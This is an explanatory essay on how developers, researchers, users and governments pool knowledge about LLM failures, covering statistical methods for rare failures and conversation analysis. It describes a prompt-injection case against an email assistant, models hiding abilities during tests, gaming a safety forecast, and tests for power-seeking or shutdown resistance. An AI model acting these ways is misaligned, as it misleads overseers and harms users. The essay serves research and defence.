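# Pooling knowledge about the unknown risks of large language models

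## What is unknown about language-model risks, and who holds which part of it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Agents are LLMs connected to tools that let them act over many steps, for example by running code or sending email. LLMs fail in ways that surprise their developers. Developers, outside researchers, users and governments each see some of these failures, and since 2019 they have tried various ways to pool what they know.

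### Why nobody can list the failures in advance

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote, so when a payroll program underpays someone, an engineer can look for the faulty line. An LLM also has code, but that code only multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. The LLM's answers depend on those numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each node of the network acts on the next. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. GPT-2, an early LLM, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

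Developers now train models further to shape their behaviour and skills, but the result is still a file of numbers, and no engineer can read it to find out what the model will do when someone asks about, say, a dose of medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had reviewers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

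Testing a language model on every possible prompt is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just twenty pieces. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still more meaningful ones than a test team could run. Models also develop abilities that nobody trained them for. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could also translate, summarise and answer questions, with limited success. OpenAI's staff likewise discovered its faults by reading its output, noticing, among other things, that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

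Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden until after release. Some risks also depend on who uses the model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also helps someone who wants to do harm. Inspecting the model will not show whether its user is a student or someone with harmful intent.

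### Five words for what goes wrong

People who report failures use several words for them, and the differences matter in practice. Suppose a company gives its staff an LLM assistant that reads their mail and can reply, forward and delete. The assistant follows instructions it finds in incoming messages, even messages from strangers.

That behaviour is a flaw, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Here the implied policy is that only the employee gives orders. "Flaw" is the broadest of the five words and covers both accidents and attacks, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

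A safety engineer would call the same behaviour a hazard and a security professional would call it a vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues define both words as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, so the choice of word depends largely on the speaker's profession. The security professional thinks of an attacker who emails the assistant an instruction to forward the payroll file. The safety engineer also thinks of a supplier who means no harm but writes "please delete my earlier messages" and causes the assistant to delete a contract.

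If the payroll file reaches the attacker, that is an incident, meaning a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. If the assistant prepares the message but the employee happens to notice and cancels it, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A strict reader could still count the cancelled message as an incident, because the assistant had already obeyed a stranger and a breach of policy is enough. Some of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared take only vulnerabilities and some take only incidents, so a person who picks the wrong word may find that nobody accepts the report.

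### Three kinds of unknown

Some risks have not occurred to anyone yet, so the only examples are risks that people once overlooked, such as herding. When several models work in a shared setting, they can start to copy one another's choices, and a bias in one model can grow as it passes through the group. Even thorough tests of one model at a time cannot reveal this.

Researchers seldom look for unknown risks. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and judged that 170 of them use prepared triggers to test for well-understood failures. Another 33 test for new variants of failures that the designers already expected. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers had documented but rarely treated as safety problems, and two could reveal something wholly unforeseen. These numbers depend on the reviewers' judgement of what counts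 as foreseen, but reclassifying a few disputed benchmarks would not change the overall imbalance.

In 2019, OpenAI listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as likely misuses of GPT-2. After two years of giving customers access to later models, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

Other risks have a name but no number. Criminals use AI to produce scams, blackmail material and fake intimate images of real people. Bengio and colleagues find such harms well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain scarce. A test score does not fill the gap, as one calculation by Yu and colleagues makes clear. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from the developer Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content, which makes the two risks look roughly comparable. Yu and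 colleagues then took account of how often each subject comes up in real conversations:

exposure per query = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Self-harm comes up in 0.05% of queries, which gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one unrefused self-harm query in every 90,000 queries. Sexual content comes up in 5.93%, which gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about one in 110, some 800 times the self-harm rate. (The paper prints a lower value for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) Both rates are only estimates for Claude, because the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, a rival product. Anthropic holds the logs that would give the right figures.

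Some risks are known to only one party. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have far stronger models than they have released. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) relayed Axios's finding that many employees no longer believe the most powerful models can be safely released to the public. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, people inside both companies now debate whether to keep future models for internal use and even whether to train new ones. These are staff opinions passed on by unnamed sources, which are weaker evidence than test results, but nobody outside the two companies can examine the models to check whether the fears are sound.

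Pooling helps most with this last kind of unknown, where someone already has the knowledge but secrecy, law or the lack of a channel prevents them from sharing it. It can also help measure a known risk when different parties hold the necessary data, such as refusal rates and usage logs, though it cannot produce a count that nobody has made. It helps only indirectly with risks that nobody has thought of, by bringing in people who look in other places and by letting someone compare observations that each seemed trivial alone. Even that fails if everyone runs the same tests, and four in five of the benchmarks in the review check for failures that researchers already understand.

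### Who sees what

| Party | Sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, unreleased models, internal test results, logs of its own service | What happens after an answer leaves the chat; use of copies that others run; flaws in rivals' models |
| Outside researcher | Behaviour of released models, often from several developers side by side | Logs, unreleased models, what the developer already knows |
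| User | Consequences in a particular job, language or home | Whether the failure is rare or common, and what caused it |
| Government tester | Some models before release; secret information about weapons and attacks | Everyday use; models that a developer does not submit |

The developer has the widest view of a model's risks, but there is still much it cannot see. Many people use a model through a product that another company has built on it. According to Pratt and Tanjaya in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the developer may have no access to data from those products, and privacy rules and fear of competitors may prevent the companies that hold the data from sharing it. Longpre and colleagues add that developers cannot find all the critical flaws themselves, especially in settings that nobody considered when they built the model. Developers also have reasons to withhold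 what they do know, because disclosure can give away trade secrets and invite lawsuits or bad publicity.

Outside researchers can try the same attack on every developer's models, which no developer does easily. They often do this through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn how it fails. Some of the flaws they find are transferable, meaning that they appear in several developers' models. But Longpre and colleagues found that a company that receives a report does not by default tell the others, so a researcher who finds the same flaw in five companies' models has to notify all five.

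A user is often the first to see harm, but sees it as a single case. Someone who gets a dangerous answer about a medicine cannot know whether the model gives that answer to one person in ten or one in a million, and may not recognise it as dangerous. Government testers, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, sometimes get a model before the public does and can check it against information that no company holds. The evaluation gap also affects their tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research.

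### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 raised the practical question of who should see a model's dangers, and when. OpenAI withheld the trained model, its data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published only a small version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It asked AI researchers to work out norms for publication, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long tried to do. It also asked governments to consider tracking the capabilities, spread and social effects of AI more systematically.

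In May OpenAI turned this into a procedure. It would publish a family of models from small to large, pausing between releases so that people could study each model and the company could weigh its effects, which it called "staged release". It would also give the larger, unpublished models to chosen outsiders, which it called "partnership-based sharing". By August four institutions had joined. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written news, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software can tell the model's text from a person's.

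The partners supplied knowledge that OpenAI did not have. The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. At Cornell, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next smaller model and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to publish the full model, which it did in November 2019. By then, OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but the company thought a working system would need to catch 99.9% or more. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

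It is hard to say what the delay achieved, because the absence of misuse is equally consistent with the pauses having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous. The delay also depended on other people's restraint. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It found these conversations difficult because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was unclear whom to approach in another organisation. Hugging Face followed OpenAI's example with a similar staged approach, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, but the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model five times as large.

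Developers have since begun holding models back again. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and now runs Anthropic, said in October 2026 that the company had held back its model Mythos for four months for safety (reported in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

### The joint recommendations and the shared protocols

In June 2022, three companies that sold access to LLMs, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, issued joint recommendations for anyone who develops or deploys one, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). They recommended that providers prohibit misuse, with published rules and the means to enforce them. Providers should also mitigate unintentional harm, including by documenting known weaknesses such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, and collaborate with stakeholders, including by publicly disclosing what they learn about safety and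 misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements of support. So did Percy Liang of Stanford, who added that more people from academia, industry and civil society needed to take part.

Of the duties, those to document and to disclose matter for pooling, and neither came with a format, a deadline or a way to check compliance. VentureBeat judged at the time that the recommendations were rather abstract and that nobody could enforce them, even on those who had signed up. Developers publish lessons of their own choosing, as OpenAI did about its first two years of selling access, but they have mostly kept the underlying reports to themselves. Four years later, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect those competitors too.

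The next attempt came from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members come from more than 100 companies, universities, charities and media organisations. It had taken up publication norms with OpenAI after GPT-2, and in 2021 it issued six recommendations on anticipating harm from published AI research. In April 2023 it began work on "shared protocols" for releasing large models. *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety* argued that nobody can fully understand the risks without people of different backgrounds working together. The steering committee included members from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Alan Turing Institute as well as Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM and Meta. In July, Partnership on AI accepted in *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* that it could not anticipate all the risks of such models, and promised a document that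 it would keep revising.

Partnership on AI (2023) published the protocols as *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* on 24 October 2023, a few months after visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference tried to break chatbots in a public contest. A foundation model is any large model that others can adapt to many uses. Partnership on AI invited comments until January 2024, and in November 2024 it extended the advice to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them. A developer selects the type of model and release on a website and receives a list of "baseline" practices, which are the minimum, and "recommended" practices for developers who want to do more.

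Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) sets out baseline and recommended practices for developers. For the most capable models offered through a controlled service, the baseline includes looking for novel risks, commissioning outside red teams, publishing test results and notifying regulators and partners of critical incidents. Working with governments and other laboratories to identify novel risks is only recommended, as is giving anonymised data to shared incident registers. A developer could therefore meet the whole baseline without comparing its unexplained observations with anyone else's. The guidance refers developers to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for help with assessing novel risks.

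The guidance is voluntary, and its influence is difficult to trace. Partnership on AI (2025) wrote that government agencies from the US standards institute NIST to the OECD had noted its guidance as an input to policy, but this does not show that developers changed what they do. Pratt and Tanjaya, writing for the same organisation, found that after releasing a model, developers monitor for abuse and collect feedback from users but generally do not share what they learn about the model's effects, either in detail or in aggregate. Anthropic's published statistics on how people use its models were an early exception. Pratt and Tanjaya list several causes, including that there is no agreement on who should document what, which leaves each organisation free to say that the job belongs to another.

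## How pooling observations reveals rare failures

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million. A tester who has 10,000 conversations with it will almost certainly miss this failure, and so will most testers at other organisations. Simple probability shows how much more they could find by pooling their results, and statisticians can estimate what the whole group has still missed.

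### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Call the probability of the failure in any one conversation p. The chance that a conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case someone sees the failure:

chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in one in a million conversations, a tester with 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. A hundred such testers would have a million conversations between them, and the chance that at least one of them sees the failure would be about 63%.

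The joint chance is below 100% because one failure per million conversations is only an average. Some sets of a million contain two or three failures, and others contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a service with the same failure rate and a million queries a day, and equates its average of one failure a day with the probability of seeing a failure that day. The two are nearly equal only when the average is far below one.

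The chance that at least one tester sees the failure is 63%, whether or not the testers share their results. But if they don't share them, only a tester who sees the failure learns about it, and that tester may dismiss a single odd answer as a fluke. Suppose people take a failure seriously only after a second sighting. The chance that any one of the hundred testers sees it at least twice is about 0.5%, while the chance that their combined records contain at least two sightings is about 26%.

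The testers also have to use different prompts. If all hundred run the same 10,000 prompts, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, they have made only 10,000 observations and their joint chance of seeing the failure is still 1%. In practice models choose their words partly at random, so repeating a prompt can reveal failures that a single answer misses. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave only its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so testers who saw only the most likely answer to each request could not have told the two models apart.

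### What a clean record shows

If testers see no failures in n independent trials, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n by the usual 95% standard. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures when the failure rate is p, equal to 0.05 and solving for p.

| Conversations | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once | Chance of seeing it at least twice | Upper bound on the rate if nobody sees it |
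|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.005% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 26% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 80% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

This upper bound can allow many failures when a model is widely used. A million conversations without a failure rule out failure rates above about three in a million, but a service that answers a billion queries a day could stay under that bound and still fail about 3,000 times a day.

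The bound also covers only conversations like those in the sample. A million English conversations without a failure reveal little about how the model behaves in Yoruba, or how a later version behaves. If the developer released ten versions during testing, and each took an equal share of the conversations, the current version was tested in only 100,000. Its upper bound is then three in 100,000, unless the testers have reason to believe that the changes did not matter.

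Testers must also recognise a failure when they see one. If the dangerous answer is a wrong dose of an uncommon drug, and only one tester in ten would notice the error, the hundred testers' chance of detecting it falls from 63% to about 10%. If none of them would notice, more conversations do not help, and adding one pharmacist would improve the chance of detection more than adding a thousand lay testers.

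### How many kinds of failure remain unseen

The rule of three deals with one failure that somebody already has in mind. A shared collection of reports covers many kinds, and it can help answer a different question, namely how likely the next report is to describe a kind that nobody has reported before. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

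chance that the next report is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds reported exactly once ÷ total number of reports

If 60 kinds of flaw appear exactly once each in a hypothetical collection of 1,000 reports, the chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 6%. Any report in the collection could have arrived last. It would then have been new only if no other report described the same kind of flaw, which is true of 60 of the 1,000 reports.

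Pooling corrects this estimate and enlarges the sample behind it. If two companies have each received one report of the same flaw, each will count it as a kind seen once, but together they can see that it has occurred twice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee for the estimate, which assumes that the observations are independent. With 95% confidence, the true chance is within about 16 percentage points of the estimate for 1,000 reports, and within 1.6 points for 100,000. Typical errors should be smaller than these worst-case limits, but an estimate from a small private collection will still be rough.

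Software testers already use the method. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds many semi-random inputs to another program to see whether it crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each route through the tested program's code as a species and each input as an animal caught by an ecologist. He ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 routes exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new route was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of routes taken exactly once had fallen to 95, and the chance of a new route was below one in a million. Any crash still to come would also be a new route, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is no higher than the chance that it takes a new route.

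A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds nobody has seen yet. It squares the number of kinds seen exactly once, then divides by double the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours of Böhme's run, it gave about 1,430 undiscovered routes, for a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, it gave about 107, for a total of 5,200. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 routes and the estimated total was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was apparently much too high and the 24-hour estimate somewhat too low. Böhme also tested the methods on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found that they became more accurate as the fuzzer tried more inputs.

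These methods assume that each new observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption by building on inputs that reach new code, so their chance of finding a given error rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates then fall well below the true risk, and that an engineer might have to run the test orders of magnitude longer to reach the safety level the estimate suggested. People who attack chatbots adapt similarly by varying prompts that nearly worked. Once someone publishes a successful prompt, a failure that was one in a million can quickly become common.

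Researchers have not yet agreed on when a fuzzing estimate can be trusted. Some have proposed waiting until the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan in February 2026, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, to test that rule on artificial programs whose true totals are known.

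Findings that arrive in clusters push the estimate the other way. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input enters a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of more than ten. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one such element, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, this cut the median error to a fifth. The same problem would arise if a researcher listed thirty new flaws in a single report on a new product, and counting that report once would fix it.

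Neither Good–Turing nor Chao1 estimates how serious the undiscovered failures are. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) comes closer to measuring practical risk by also counting situations that a machine-learning system has encountered too few times to handle reliably, but a rare situation can be harmless or disastrous.

### What the overlap between two teams reveals

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many in a second catch carry the mark. This is capture–recapture, and it works for lists of flaws too. In an invented example, one team finds 40 flaws in a model, another finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found 10 of the first team's 40, or a quarter. If it has found a quarter of all the flaws there are, its 50 are a quarter of 200:

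estimated total = 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200

The teams have found 80 different flaws between them, so about 120 remain. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total from about 200 to 189. Neither team could calculate either estimate from its own list alone.

The estimate depends heavily on the teams working independently. If both start with the same well-known tricks and find 25 of the same flaws, the estimate falls to 80, and since they have found 65 different flaws, they will believe they are nearly finished. Some flaws are also easier for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate even if the teams never talk. If the teams instead divide the work, with one looking for privacy leaks and the other for dangerous chemistry, they may share only 2 flaws, and the estimate rises to 1,000.

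Such differences help when the goal is to find flaws rather than count them. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, compared the scanner's findings with those of AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws (which allow attacks on databases) that the scanner had found, but only 8% of the missing resource limits and none of the cross-site request forgeries, in which one website triggers actions on another. The comparison used the scanner's findings as the answer key, so these percentages don't measure how much the scanner itself missed.

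The teams also have to agree on when two reports describe the same flaw. In the invented example, if they miss half of the 10 matches because the descriptions differ, the estimate doubles to 400. If they wrongly match another 10 pairs, it halves to 100. A shared report format reduces such errors, but the teams still have to decide whether two prompts that both extract a password exploit the same weakness.

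Software inspectors have long used capture–recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a design, often with no way to check the estimate. Eick and colleagues introduced the method to software inspection and applied it to 13 review sessions in which the true number of defects was unknown, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which tries the method on links within a computer-checked proof.

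Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture on cases where the true total was known. He replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while shutting down the software that relays their logs, then estimated how many actions the agents had taken. Using two activity logs and a record of what the agents had changed by the end, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two activity logs, which lost records in the same outages, the interval contained it in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were too low by 54 actions on average. He excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and counting all of them as failures lowers the 269-of-277 result from 97% to 90%.

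In an earlier experiment with simulated losses, Theodoro matched records by what each action did instead of by an exact identifier. In one of two environments, the share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 95% to 40%, and the output showed no sign of the error. Flaw reports have no exact identifiers and consist largely of free text, so matching them is probably harder. Capture–recapture totals for LLM flaws are therefore best treated as rough estimates, and a large overlap between the flaws found by similar teams is weak evidence that few remain.

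### Forecasting failures from small samples

All of these methods need somebody to have seen failures, or else they give only an upper bound. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. They started from the fact that a model which refuses a harmful request usually has some small probability of complying. A tester who measures that probability for each prompt learns how close the model came to failing, even when every actual answer was a refusal. If the prompts have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is

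1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which is the detection formula with a separate probability for each prompt.

Most of the risk comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test set. These scores lay roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare each one was. They extended the line to forecast the scores of prompts too rare to appear in the test.

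The researchers tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer across 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still about fiftyfold, so some errors must have been much larger.

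The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown, where its forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. But in every test the small and large sets came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their sets were also far smaller than the billions of queries a popular chatbot receives.

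Measuring small probabilities is expensive if it means sampling thousands of answers to every prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by making a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They alter the numbers that the network computes as it writes, so that harmful answers become more common, and collect answers from the copy. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy:

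estimated risk = average over all answers of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy)

With 500 samples, the method could estimate risks of around one in 10,000. It requires access to a model's inner workings, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on a company's private ones. Estimates for the rarest failures remain unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that existing methods can be biased or return zero for a real risk.

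Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report the toughest test of the Jones forecast so far in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts labelled "toxic" in WildChat, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show mathematically that a forecast can fail this way when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that real users send. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of prompts. By the detection formula, a test set of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of containing at least one such attack, and a set of 891 has about a 94% chance. If the test set contains no attacks of a given kind, a line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts cannot predict how the model will respond to them.

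Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the forecast fits. In that experiment, this cut the squared error about sixtyfold. They tried it only on models with up to 8 billion weights, and they warn that a model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking a password later in its reply. Developers can also add the missing kinds of prompt to their tests. A kind missing from one company's test set may be common in a rival's logs or an outside researcher's collection. Adding even a few examples of it may improve the forecast more than another million prompts from the company's usual source.

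## What ordinary users reveal through use, complaints and consultation

Testers can only try prompts that someone thought of, but users bring problems, habits and moods that no test team could fully anticipate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Others can learn from these users by collecting their complaints, analysing their conversations or asking what worries them.

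### From single complaints to a pattern

One bad experience with a chatbot does not show whether the fault is common. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent reporting system. Anyone affected by a particular AI product could report what happened, including patients or relatives who never used it. An administrator would combine the reports as they arrive and act when they show a pattern. A developer acting as administrator can fix the product quickly, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. A charity or regulator has little information beyond the reports and cannot change the product, though it can go to the press or the courts. A customer, such as a hospital that has bought an AI note-taker, falls between the two.

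Two American systems show the difference that combining reports makes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply. Academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is instead used to find side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and doctors first learned of several side effects this way. Dai, Raji and colleagues found no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different products, and flaw-reporting schemes usually deal with one flaw at a time.

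The administrator needs a way to tell a real pattern from chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer one for cases where a product may harm some groups more than others. It starts from a simple ratio:

overrepresentation = group's share of the reports ÷ group's share of all users

The administrator sets a threshold and flags any group that clearly exceeds it. The threshold should be above 1, because some groups complain more readily than others. Suppose no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harmful event. A group with an overrepresentation of 1.75 then suffers harm at no less than 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate. The administrator cannot confirm the figure of 1.25 from the reports, and so has to assume it or estimate it from other data.

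There is also a problem of timing. Reports arrive one by one, and anyone who checks for a pattern after every report will sooner or later find one by luck. One of the paper's tests avoids this by treating the reports as a series of bets. Say that young men are 10% of the people who received a vaccine and the threshold is 2, so the administrator wants to know whether they file more than 20% of the reports. The administrator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that they do. With the largest bet the method allows, each report from a young man multiplies the money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If young men file exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is

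0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

so the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the $1 ever grows to $290 is at most 1 in 290. If young men file half the reports, the money passes $290 after about 32 reports. An administrator who watches 29 groups and raises an alarm at $290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they look. (The actual method adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.)

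Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried this on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They fed in the reports in the order they had arrived. With a threshold of 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 69 reports, which would have been between 22 February and 28 March 2021. Studies confirmed only later that young men were the worst-affected group. But the researchers already knew to pick out myocarditis, and they could estimate each group's share of vaccinated people from government data. Outsiders have no equivalent data for the users of a chatbot.

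### What conversations show

Most users never file a complaint, but the developer still has their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies conversations with its model Claude without having staff read them. Claude first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups the summaries into clusters by meaning. Claude gives each cluster a title and a description, and sorts the clusters into broader categories that an analyst can browse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics were known, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

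In a sample of one million conversations with Claude, the largest category was web and app development, at just over 10%. Smaller clusters included dream interpretation and running fantasy role-playing games. For safety, Clio was most useful where no single conversation looked suspicious. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, which is allowed, but the accounts belonged to a spam network and Anthropic removed them. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's automatic misuse filters, which had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

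Clio's privacy protections make it much less useful for finding rare problems. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. A final check removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio will not reveal, for example, a single case of extreme misuse. Outsiders also cannot use the published clusters for a Good–Turing estimate, which depends on the number of kinds seen exactly once. When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they switch off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and they can trace results back to accounts.

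In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by teams at Stanford, at Oxford and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote questions, tested them on the public WildChat collection, and then received combined answers for about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May, without seeing the conversations themselves. The Stanford team found that in more than half of its sample people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The Oxford team found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed and to be more positive when it was warm. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers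 more time.

The teams are free to publish findings that embarrass Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential business information and anything that would help people misuse Claude. To prevent misuse, it edited or removed clusters describing how users had got around its safeguards. These clusters made up less than 5% of the conversations in each study, but they are probably among the most valuable to other developers, whose safeguards may have the same gaps.

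According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the uncommon uses.

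The appendix warns researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is. Claude will find a fault in every conversation if asked to. It also tends to exaggerate, and can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" in a cluster's description. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories for counting and the clusters as a guide to what each category contains.

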